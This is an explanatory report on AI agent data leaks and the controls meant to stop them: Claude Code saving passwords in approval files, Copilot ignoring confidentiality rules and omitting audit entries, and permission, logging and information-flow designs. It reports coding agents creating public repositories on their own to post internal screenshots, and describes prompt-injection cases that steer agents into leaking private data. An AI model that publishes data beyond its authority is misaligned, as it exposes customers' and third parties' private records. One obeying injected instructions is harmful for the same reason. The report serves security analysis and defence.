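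## Claude Code's saved approvals and the screenshots agents made public

In autumn 2026, two security companies reported data leaks on public GitHub pages. Apiiro found passwords in the files where Claude Code records its users' approvals, and Glow found internal screenshots that coding agents had posted for code reviewers. Privacy settings don't prevent such leaks, because they govern only what an AI provider does with the data it receives. Neither case involved an attacker, and the developers had approved or requested something ordinary.

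### How an approval becomes a stored password

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. The user can approve once, approve and not be asked again, switch to auto mode (in which an automated check replaces most prompts), or refuse (Blanco, 2026, *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*). If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code can write a rule to settings.local.json in the project. It then runs matching commands without asking, including in later sessions.

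The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that a saved approval rule can be a pattern, such as any command beginning with "npm test", or one exact command. An exact rule contains the whole command, including any password in it.

Claude Code can save a password that the developer never typed. In an example from *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026), a developer asks for a quick look at a test database. The agent takes the password from the project's configuration, puts it in the command and asks for approval. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code copies the password in plain text to a second file.

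Apiiro reproduced this with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to Claude Code rather than the models. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote full approved commands to a project file by default.

An exact rule is a safer limit on the agent because it allows only one command. A pattern can leave out the password, but it allows every command that matches. Developers can avoid this trade-off by keeping the password in an environment variable, a named value that the command looks up when it runs, so that the saved rule contains only the variable's name.

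### How the file reaches GitHub

Claude Code is designed to keep the file private. When it first writes the file in a Git repository, it adds the file to a list that tells Git what to ignore in all of the user's projects. But that list applies only on that computer, and Claude Code does not add the file to the project's own ignore list, which would be copied with the code.

According to Cornelißen, this protection fails in three situations:

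- The folder becomes a Git repository only after Claude Code has written the file.
- Somebody copies the project to another computer, where the user's list has no such entry.
- Somebody has already committed the file, so Git keeps tracking it and each new approval joins it without warning.

After that, an ordinary push to a public repository publishes the approvals. Deleting the file later does not remove the password from the Git history or from forks (other users' copies of the repository on GitHub).

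In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed Claude Code's settings file. Claude Code's instructions for making commits warn against including two common types of credential file, but do not mention the settings file. The co-author label does not prove that the agent first added the file, since a developer may have committed it earlier. A developer may also have told the agent to commit everything.

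Many developers probably did not know that the file could contain passwords. Even the security company UpGuard, which analysed 18,470 public Claude configuration files, wrote that such files "do not contain credentials or other inherently sensitive data".

Evidence to the contrary had existed since at least April, when TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reported on a scan of roughly 46,500 npm packages. The file was in 428 of them, and 33 copies contained live credentials. A user's personal Git ignore list would not have helped, because it does not control what a developer puts in a package.

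### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro's Shmulik Cohen and Matan Giladi searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of Claude Code's settings file in 103,617 repositories. They counted a value as a secret if it matched a provider's known key format, or if it was a password or token next to a public server's address, and in both cases an AI reviewer had to agree. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that 636 of the secrets matched a key format and 743 were passwords or tokens next to a server address.

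The researchers rightly did not try any of the credentials or connect to the servers, since logging in with a stranger's password would have been an intrusion. As a result, nobody knows how many of the credentials worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The count may include some placeholders and expired keys that the AI reviewer accepted. The true total could also be higher, because the criteria exclude ordinary passwords for servers on internal networks.

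Published breakdowns of the total disagree, mostly because some reports confuse files with secrets.

| Where the secrets were | Extent | Different secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 files | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file only | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Shared settings files, agent transcripts and other places | Includes 298 shared settings files | 426 (by subtraction) |
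| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files, but that is the number of files, some of which contained more than one secret. The files contained 1,379 secrets. Adding the 1,160 found elsewhere (734 + 426) gives Apiiro's total of 2,539, whereas InfoQ's figures add up to 2,282.

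About 1.1% of the current files contained a secret, and more than a third of those secrets opened a database directly. Apiiro's examples include an administrator's cloud key belonging to a database vendor and the owner password for a database of medical records. Half of the repositories with a secret in the current file had exposed it for at least 217 days. The risk grows with use. About one in ten files over 8 KB contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 under 500 bytes.

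Apiiro then ran two popular secret scanners on the 1,122 files. One flagged 564, the other flagged 643, and 215 were flagged by neither. A database password in the middle of a command has no standard key format and can look like any other word. Apiiro sells security software and benefits from alarming totals, but the basic problem does not depend on its count, because Anthropic's own documentation confirms how Claude Code saves approvals.

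### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied on the discussion site Hacker News on 7 November, and Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes him. He said that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saved, and that the team was looking into prevention. He also said users should not commit the file, recommended secret scanning and auto mode, and called permission rules "old hat".

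Cherny argued that the published copies "were manually created and checked in", because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it. This doesn't follow, because the automatic protection fails in all three situations Cornelißen describes, and none of them requires anyone to create the file by hand. The commits with Claude as co-author also count against Cherny's explanation, though it may still be true of some repositories.

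Auto mode does not fully solve the problem either. Another commenter pointed out that it can still ask about a sensitive command, and that the user's approval can then be saved in the same file. Cherny called this a "good catch" and said Anthropic planned to prototype both a fix in auto mode and basic secret scanning, but as of 8 November the company had given no date for either. Unless the scanning could recognise passwords inside commands, it would miss many of the files that existing tools miss.

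Anthropic had more than a year to act after a user reported the behaviour on 11 August 2025. A bot closed that report in January as "not planned" after 60 days without activity. Users filed three more reports, and according to Apiiro, Anthropic replied to none of them. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) adds that one later report described Claude Code writing sensitive commands to a different file that Git did not ignore at all.

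In the meantime, Apiiro advises developers to replace every credential the file has ever contained before cleaning up the repository. Apiiro began notifying owners on 2 November. Where it had no private contact, it opened public issues asking owners to replace the secret. Those issues may also have drawn strangers' attention to the secret, but that was probably better than leaving the owner unaware.

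### How screenshots for reviewers became public

The screenshot leaks began with sensible requests, such as asking an agent to fix a page's layout, take before-and-after pictures and submit the work for review. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, reports that agents publicly posted more than 13,000 internal images while doing such tasks. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were spread across more than 900 repositories.

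Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub lets people upload images to a pull request in a web browser, but its command-line tool could add only text. Agents working in a terminal therefore couldn't attach images directly, so some put them in a public repository and linked to them from the private pull request.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5 on a private version of Minesweeper. According to the agent, GitHub fetches pictures in a pull request without signing in, so reviewers would see a broken image if the file was in a private repository. To make the screenshots visible while keeping them out of the project itself, the agent "created a new public repo". It could have told the developer that it had no private way to attach the images, but this would have left the task unfinished.

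In one of the real cases, at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent checked a fix to an internal billing screen and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records to a repository it had created in the developer's personal GitHub account. Glow says the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames in 93% of cases, so a company that checked only its own GitHub organisation would have missed nearly all of them. Ordinary secret scanners would not have helped much, because they read text, not images.

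Developers at about a third of the affected organisations were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large companies, the agent had found the tool on its own.

In early July, agents at one software vendor began posting screenshots publicly as a workaround. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent follows for a particular kind of task. The agents went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

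*PixelLeak* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-generated article, reports that GitHub has since added a command-line option for attaching images. It warns that agents with an old skill may keep using the public route, so companies need to correct the saved instructions as well as update the tool.

### How Glow linked the posts to agents

Glow says that every case it investigated began when a developer asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked. It does not explain how it determined whether an agent or a developer had posted each image. The evidence it describes varies in strength.

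The saved skills at the software vendor are strong evidence because they are instructions written for agents to follow. The label gitshot leaves on its uploads identifies the tool, but a developer could have run it by hand. The lab test shows that an agent can come up with the workaround on its own. Glow calls the agent's reasoning "representative" of what happened at many of the organisations, but one test on a toy project cannot establish how often it happened elsewhere.

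The total of 13,000 may therefore include images that people posted without an agent's help. Glow sells security products, and no independent group appears to have repeated the count. The exposed images are public either way, but both points are reasons for caution about blaming agents for all of them.

### What the developers had agreed to

A developer who chooses "don't ask again" agrees to let Claude Code run a command in future without another prompt. The developer does not clearly agree to have the command's text stored, let alone published. A careful developer could have noticed the password on the screen, but nothing in the phrase "don't ask again" suggests that the password will be saved in a file, and a developer would need to know Git fairly well to foresee how that file could become public.

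Deleting the saved approval withdraws the agent's permission to run the command without asking, but it doesn't remove copies of the password that are already in the Git history or on other people's machines.

The request for screenshots implied that they were for the colleagues who would review the change, but the agent's workaround made them visible to everyone. If the agent asked before creating the repository, the developer may have approved the command without noticing that the repository would be public. Even if the developer had noticed, they had no authority to publish the utility company's billing records, so their approval would not have been valid consent from the people whose data it was.

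Employers may also struggle to remove the images. Most were in personal accounts, some possibly belonging to people who had since left, so Glow advises companies to check former employees' accounts too. An employer may have to ask a former employee to delete the images, and it cannot be sure that nobody has downloaded them.

### How often users approve, and the case for fewer prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to the technology blog Flowhat (2026). By August its figure was 97%. Anthropic may have counted different users or kinds of command each time, so the increase does not necessarily mean that people became less careful.

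If an agent mostly proposes safe commands, a careful user should approve most of them, so a high approval rate does not prove fatigue. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence because approving them was always wrong, and people caught only 13.6% of them. Hyrax reports that the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Differences between the people who reached 50 prompts and those who did not could explain some of this fall, but it is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention.

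Frequent prompts can contribute to a leak as well as fail to stop one, because people who tire of them have a reason to choose "don't ask again". That choice is how passwords got into the settings file.

The argument for fewer prompts is that automated checks do not get tired. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. In Anthropic's data from real use, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two sets of sessions may have involved different work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic also says that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so the company has a commercial reason to favour the feature. Still, there is fairly convincing evidence that people are poor at spotting dangerous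 commands on a busy screen.

It is less clear that a classifier would have prevented these two leaks. The database commands in Apiiro's study could be reasonable, and the harm came afterwards, when Claude Code saved its own rule. A check of only whether a command is safe to run would presumably let them through. A classifier would probably have had a better chance of stopping the screenshot leak, because creating a public repository for private work is itself suspicious. Auto mode had blocked a similar upload inside Anthropic. Glow does not state which permission mode it used in the Minesweeper test, so the test cannot show whether auto mode would have caught the leak.

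Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow instead advises security teams to configure agents not to work unattended. That could help if the person watching sees where the images are going, but it could also produce another long series of prompts that the developer clicks through.

Permission prompts would be more useful if they appeared less often and explained the consequences of approval. Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its permission prompts, which suggests they exercise judgement when a question seems worth their time, although many of those rejections were probably about the approach, not safety. Before creating the repository for the Minesweeper screenshots, an agent could have warned that anyone on the internet would be able to see them. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command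 containing a password, Claude Code could say that it will save the password and where, or preferably leave the password out of the saved approval.

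## Microsoft 365 Copilot's ignored confidentiality labels and missing log entries

An employer can set a central rule on which documents an AI assistant may use, rather than depend on staff to read permission prompts carefully, and then check the assistant's audit log to see whether the rule worked. Both safeguards have failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. In early 2026 Copilot summarised emails that such a rule should have excluded. In 2025 a researcher reported that Copilot could read files without leaving an entry for them in the log.

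### How a label and a rule keep a document out of Copilot's answers

Copilot Chat answers an employee's question by searching the emails and files that the employee has permission to open. Unless the company sets further limits, Copilot can process all these items, whatever their classification, according to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*. An employee who asks about next year's budget might get a summary of a confidential redundancy plan that a colleague sent her.

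A sensitivity label is a classification, such as "Confidential" or "Public", that a person or the company's software attaches to a file or email. Some labels also encrypt the item and restrict what people may do with it. A label that does neither has no effect on its own on what Copilot reads. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) therefore tells administrators to check a label's usage rights, and whether any Copilot rule refers to it, before assuring the legal department that Copilot cannot read the files.

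Such rules belong to data loss prevention (DLP), software that checks content against a company's policies and blocks uses they forbid. Microsoft gives the example of a company whose rule excludes items labelled "Personal" or "Highly Confidential" from Copilot. If a question leads Copilot to a "Personal" file, the rule should work roughly as follows:

1. Copilot finds the file among the items the user may open.
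2. The DLP software compares the file's label with the rule.
3. The label matches, so Copilot does not use the file's content.
4. Copilot writes its answer from the other items.

The excluded file can still appear in the answer's citations, and a title such as "Leeds office closure" reveals a lot by itself. Accounts differ on whether users can tell that a blocked item exists. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) found that users saw no trace of a blocked document. In the same site's test a year later, Copilot acknowledged that a blocked email existed but refused to disclose its content.

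The rule does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or the contents of files that users upload with a question. It originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage, but Microsoft (2026) planned to extend it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere by the end of June. A larger gap is that the rule does not cover unlabelled sensitive items. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft expects to offer a control for them in January 2027.

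Microsoft also supplies a default DLP policy for Copilot that scans users' prompts for sensitive information. According to Microsoft, the policy starts in simulation mode, which only logs matches. An administrator who sees it in the policy list might easily assume that it is blocking them.

### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite a data loss prevention (DLP) rule against it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. DLP rules of this kind were still fairly new for emails, as Microsoft had scheduled their general release for August 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

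| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first reported the fault |
| 3 February | Microsoft described it in a service advisory |
| 10 February | Microsoft was rolling out a fix |
| 20 February | Microsoft said the fix had reached most affected environments |
| 24 February | Microsoft's target for completing the repair |

In the advisory, Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders even when they had confidential labels. It has not publicly explained the error further. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) asked whether the rule had failed for those folders since its release or only after a later change, and pointed out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test.

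A security executive told TechInformed (2026) that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction". A model may fail to follow an instruction in a prompt, but a DLP rule is supposed to exclude the content regardless of what the model would do with it. Microsoft's explanation suggests that the fault was in the software around the model, so clearer wording on the label would not have helped.

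TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service flagged the problem internally, but Microsoft has not said how many organisations it affected. Copilot had about 15 million paid seats at the time, but that figure is a poor guide to the damage because the fault mattered only to organisations that had set up the rule and had labelled emails in those two folders.

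### Whether it matters that users could already read the emails

Microsoft's full reply appears in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The company said the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". It acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails, and said it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide.

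The first claim is probably right, and it matters. The emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages, and there is no evidence that the fault showed them to a colleague or an outsider. Microsoft was already hosting its customers' mailboxes, despite the alarming headline of Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026). The fault was far less serious than publishing private files on GitHub.

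But the reply concerns what the user may read, and the rule restricts what Copilot may process. Copilot searches only items the user may open, so every email the rule blocks is one the user could already read. If the user's access were enough to justify processing by Copilot, the rule would have no purpose. Microsoft's own documentation separates the two permissions. The user first needs permission to see an item, and the company can then exclude it from Copilot.

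That second limit is desirable for practical reasons. Microsoft warns that without DLP rules, one compromised account with Copilot becomes "an AI-powered data exfiltration tool", because an intruder can ask for secrets instead of searching for them. An honest employee might also paste a summary into a document for outsiders without realising that it came from a confidential email. This risk has since fallen for files that Copilot generates. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since 1 July 2026 these files have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the material used.

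Copilot's access to a file or email can also affect people other than the user. A law firm may have promised a client that it would keep their papers away from AI tools. If Copilot summarises a lawyer's email about the case, the firm has broken that promise even if only the lawyer reads the summary.

Microsoft's claim that its policies remained intact is accurate only in the sense that customers' settings had not changed. The settings did not do what Microsoft had said they would. The employer had refused consent for a particular use of its emails through the control Microsoft provided, and Copilot used them that way anyway. There is no sign that the emails left Microsoft's service, so the case barely fits even a wide definition of exfiltration, but the processing was still unauthorised.

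Customers could do little to prevent this fault. In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable it made existing protections. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing protects data from changes in a provider's code, and suggested that worried customers look at supplying their own encryption keys. That might not have stopped this fault, because a service must be able to decrypt emails to search them for a user.

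A customer could have tried to measure the damage by searching Copilot's audit records for successful reads of confidential emails, since those records can include the label of each item Copilot read. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) says that Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or 365 with its E5 licence. Under the shorter limit, records from 20 February expired in August. The search could also have missed some emails, because Copilot had not always logged every item it read.

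### Files that Copilot read without logging

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed by chance that the audit log sometimes didn't show that Copilot had read a file it summarised. He was testing a product that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that the omission could happen by accident, but that a dishonest employee could also cause it deliberately to hide what they had read before leaving for a competitor.

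Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Bargury presented his research on Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to the OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024). If it was the same problem, some customers' logs may have been incomplete for a year or more.

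Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a single test after the fix, independent of both Microsoft and Korman, in which the record correctly listed the files.

Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether to tell customers. Korman says that Microsoft told him on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the fault. It also declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It first explained that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that it would install this fix for them. Korman replied that Microsoft's published policy was different, and the company then told him that it would not issue a CVE because the flaw was "important" and not "critical". He accepts that this second reason is consistent with the policy, though he disagrees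 with the policy.

Microsoft's first reason makes sense for most flaws in an online service, where an automatic repair leaves the customer with nothing to do. But Korman has much the better argument about the audit log, because a repair in August does not add the entries that were missing in July. A hospital that uses the log to show who opened patients' records, or a company relying on it in a lawsuit, needs to know that the log for that period may be incomplete.

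His claim that any organisation using Copilot "probably" had a wrong log is less well supported. He gives no count of missing entries, and he could not retrieve the chat in which he had noticed the problem by chance. The AI Incident Database entry *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* relies on his account alone. Microsoft could have settled the question by publishing its own figures.

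Another gap appeared soon afterwards in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found four kinds of administrative change, including changes to an agent's sharing and authentication, that left no record even though Microsoft's documentation said they were logged. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in later tests two were again missing from the log some or all of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, but any customer could repeat its test by carrying out a known action, waiting a day and checking whether it appears in the log.

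### What a log needs to verify consent

To verify consent from a log, an investigator has to compare what happened with what somebody had agreed to. So each entry has to identify the person who made the request, the agent, the approval the agent relied on, the data and its amount, the destination, and the result.

Common standards require less. A widely used US government control, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires logs to record the type, time, place, source and outcome of an event and the identities involved. It does not specifically mention an approval or an amount. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) finds a more serious omission in AIMS, a scheme for authorising agents. The minimum log fields in AIMS include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. The postmark-mcp thefts would have looked like ordinary emails in a log with only those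 fields.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes fuller records that include the instruction behind an action, the permissions in force and the status of any approval. The common fields Microsoft documents for its Copilot records cover about half of what is needed.

| What the entry needs | Documented fields in Copilot's audit records |
|---|---|
| Person | The user's identity |
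| Agent | Name, identifier and version |
| Approval relied on | None; policy details appear when a policy blocks or restricts access |
| Data | Each item's identifier, name and sensitivity label |
| Destination | Whether Copilot used web search, and which company's model it used; no general recipient field |
| Amount | A message size field, "currently not used" |
| Result | Success or failure for each item |

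The system that releases the data, such as a file store or a mail service, is the best one to write the log entry because it handles the actual transfer. An agent's own log can contain only information the agent has and reports, so a host's log could not have revealed postmark-mcp's hidden recipient.

When Copilot opens a file for someone, the log shows a Copilot interaction instead of the usual entry for a person opening a file. Korman thinks this is correct, since the user did not open the file directly. But when the Copilot entry omitted the file, as Korman found, there was no file-access entry to reveal the omission. Microsoft could have the file store write its own entry, marked as access through Copilot. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that auditors test a log's completeness against a record the agent does not write, as these entries would be. MCP's trace identifiers can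 help match entries in the two records.

Finally, nobody should be able to change the entries later without detection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a common method, the hash chain. The system calculates a short fingerprint of each entry from its main contents, its sequence number and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match.

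An administrator with full control of the log could still rewrite every later entry and recalculate the fingerprints. To catch this, another party has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. Even then, the chain protects only entries that exist, so a log that omitted a file from the start, as Copilot's did, would pass the check.

### A sample entry

Suppose Priya, who works for a small company, asks an office assistant to send the March invoice to Maria, an outside accountant. The assistant shows her the file and the address, and she approves sending one message before 10:30. The company's approval service saves this as approval 977. The mail service then sends the email and writes this log entry.

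| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | 4182; 1 December 2026, 10:14 |
| Person | priya@company.example |
| Agent | Office assistant, version 3.2 |
| Approval relied on | 977 |
| Data | march-invoice.pdf, labelled "Internal", with a fingerprint of the file |
| Destination | maria@accountant.example |
| Amount | One file, 84,000 bytes |
| Result | Accepted by the accountant's mail server |
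| Previous entry's fingerprint | Fingerprint of entry 4181 |

An auditor opens approval 977 and compares it with the entry. The person, file and address match, the time is before 10:30, and no other entry uses the same approval. On this evidence, the transfer was within what Priya had approved.

Such an entry would show several failures seen in other products. If the software had added a hidden recipient, the destination field would contain an address not in approval 977. If it had attached a whole folder, the amount might be 84 million bytes instead of 84,000. A second email to Maria would also stand out, because the approval covered only one.

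The mail service has to get the approval from the approval service and check it there. If it accepted an approval number from the agent, a faulty or manipulated agent could cite approval 977 for any email.

### Where a complete log still falls short

The sample entry shows that Priya approved the transfer, but not that she read the details, so an approval number can make a careless click seem more authoritative than it is. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the related point that an audit trail can accurately record whatever an agent does without showing that the intent behind it was legitimate. If a malicious document had caused the assistant to propose the email, the entry would still name Priya. Copilot's records have a field for prompt injections, but it helps only when Microsoft's software detects them.

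A log entry, like a wire capture, records nothing after the transfer, so it cannot show how long Maria's firm keeps the invoice, what the firm uses it for or whether the firm would delete it on request.

Transfers inside a provider are even harder to follow. A Copilot record can show that the assistant read an email and which company's model it used, but it does not list every system that handled the text or show whether any of them kept a temporary copy. Microsoft also writes the log itself. A customer who exports the entries each day would notice if Microsoft later changed them, but has no independent record to check for missing entries.

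According to *AI Identity*, no standard format for logs that trace data across several companies has yet been widely adopted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever coordinates a group of agents responsible for keeping their records consistent, and recommends that developers let end users inspect what an agent did for them. Letting users do this would improve consent, because employers' audit tools are mainly for administrators, and the person who gave an approval is often best placed to notice that the agent exceeded it.

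More detailed logs also collect more private data. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* marks file names and addresses, among other fields, as personal information, and its sample records include the user's network address. A file name alone can reveal an employee's illness or dismissal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that logs containing prompts and retrieved documents are a valuable target for thieves. Claude Code's file of saved approvals is a small example of a record that leaked information.

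Office 365 for IT Pros describes the law firm Redgrave's concern that if a log shows Copilot briefly opened a file while answering a question, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as potentially relevant. This risk gives companies a reason to log less, but those with a legal duty to keep access records cannot simply do so.

*aiAuthZ* partly solves this problem. Its log stores private content in encrypted form and calculates the chain from fingerprints of that content, so the system can erase the content after the retention period without breaking the chain. An auditor can still verify that each decision took place. But the entry itself remains, and if the file is about someone's illness, an entry showing that a particular colleague's assistant opened it may already reveal too much.

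## Permission systems that limit where an agent can send data

Permission systems are meant to stop unauthorised transfers before data leaves, either by limiting what an agent may do or by tracking where its data came from. Audit logs can reveal such transfers only afterwards.

### Rules, approval modes and sandboxes

Coding agents usually combine permission rules, approval modes and a sandbox. A permission rule allows a tool or command, forbids it, or makes the agent ask first. The approval mode determines what happens to requests that no rule covers. The agent may ask the user, use an automated check (as in Claude Code's auto mode), or go ahead without asking (as in Copilot CLI's autopilot mode).

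A sandbox works from outside the agent's process. If a command tries to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the model's output. A sandbox is therefore much harder for a prompt injection to defeat than an instruction in the prompt.

A sandbox can't distinguish a proper message from an improper one if both go to a permitted destination. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can make the agent send private data in a plausible message. Similarly, a developer who permits connections to GitHub permits them to both public and private repositories, because both are at the same address.

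### Why permission for a whole tool is too coarse

According to *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code and Cursor apply fairly detailed permissions to their built-in tools, but users can only approve an MCP tool as a whole, either once or always.

In one example, an agent is answering a customer's enquiry. The user chooses "always allow" for a file-search tool so that the agent can find prices in the sales folder. Later, the agent uses the same tool to search the whole home directory, then sends what it finds with an email tool that the user has also approved. The user sees no prompt at either step. Limiting "always allow" to one project doesn't help, because the limit only controls when the permission applies, so the tool can still search outside the project.

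The servers behind these tools often have too much access as well. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers that connect to databases. For 207 of them, the setup instructions called for more authority than the code appeared to use. Of the 47 servers whose instructions called for full administrative rights, 31 only read and inserted records.

MAP limits each server to read-only, write or administrative access, and blocks requests that exceed that limit before they reach the database. In a test by its developers, MAP stopped a reporting server from deleting a table, even though the server's password allowed the deletion. But a read-only server can still read a table of salaries and pass it to an agent that publishes it. Preventing that requires checking where the data goes next.

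### How labels follow the data

Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe labels that record who may read the data and whether its source is trusted.

Suppose Ana and Ben run a small firm. Ana asks her agent to compare their unpublished price list with a competitor's web page and post the result. The agent makes one tool call to read the price list and another to fetch the page, then writes the comparison.

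| Data | Who may read it | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | Ana and Ben | Yes |
| Competitor's page | Everyone | No |
| Comparison made from both | Ana and Ben | No |

The comparison gets the stricter value from each column. Only people who may read both sources may read it, and it counts as untrusted because one of the sources is untrusted. The software blocks the agent from posting it on the firm's public blog but allows the agent to post it in a channel that only Ana and Ben can read.

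To state the rule formally, let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. For a text made from x and y:

R(xy) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The software may send x to a destination whose readers form the set D only if:

D ⊆ R(x)

Here R(comparison) = {Ana, Ben} ∩ everyone = {Ana, Ben}. All of the private channel's readers are in this set, but some of the blog's readers are not.

The software can apply this rule without interpreting the comparison. It would block the public post even if the model had left out every private price, because it cannot trace which source influenced which part of a model's answer.

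This rule limits disclosure, but a hostile web page could still trick the agent into other actions, such as deleting the price list. Costa and colleagues therefore add a second rule for consequential actions, meaning those that could do real harm. The software allows them only if the call and all its inputs come from trusted sources. Once the competitor's page is in the conversation, it may influence everything the model does next, so a strict version of this rule would block even the private post if posting counts as consequential.

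The second rule can be useful on its own. If Ana tells the agent to publish the price list and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the software can treat her request as intentional. In the GitHub demonstration, this rule would have let a developer use the agent to copy a bug fix from a private repository to a public one until the agent read a stranger's issue. But the second rule alone would not have stopped the agents that published internal screenshots, because they could have done so without being influenced by a stranger's text. The rule about readers would have stopped them if someone had labelled the screenshots as internal.

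### SAMOS: labels on tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, applies information flow control to MCP. Its system, SAMOS, is a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator labels each tool "high" or "low" twice, once for the confidentiality of what it reads and once for the places it writes to. The gateway keeps one label for the whole session and updates it after each tool call.

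Ntousakis tested the design on one case, the GitHub demonstration. The agent reads issues from a public repository, so the session becomes "low". When the malicious issue leads the agent to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the attempt because it is a "high" read in a "low" session. The private data never enters the conversation, so the agent cannot leak it.

This is effective, but it also blocks harmless actions. If Ana's agent visited the competitor's page first, it could not then read her price list, even to write a private note. Ntousakis suggests future versions could use a separate session and agent for the public material.

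Labelling whole tools is also difficult when one tool opens both public and private repositories, as GitHub's file-reading tool does. The tool would have to report which kind it had opened, or its developer would have to split it into two tools.

SAMOS also assumes that tools' behavior matches their labels. The email tool in postmark-mcp would have kept its label after the update that made it copy users' messages. The thesis gives no figures for other attacks or for how much ordinary work the gateway blocks.

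### CaMeL: planning without reading the data

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models so that untrusted text never reaches the one that plans. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. For Ana's request it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model reads her request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program: read the price list, fetch the page, compare them, post the result in the private channel.
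2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the file and the page without showing them to the planning model.
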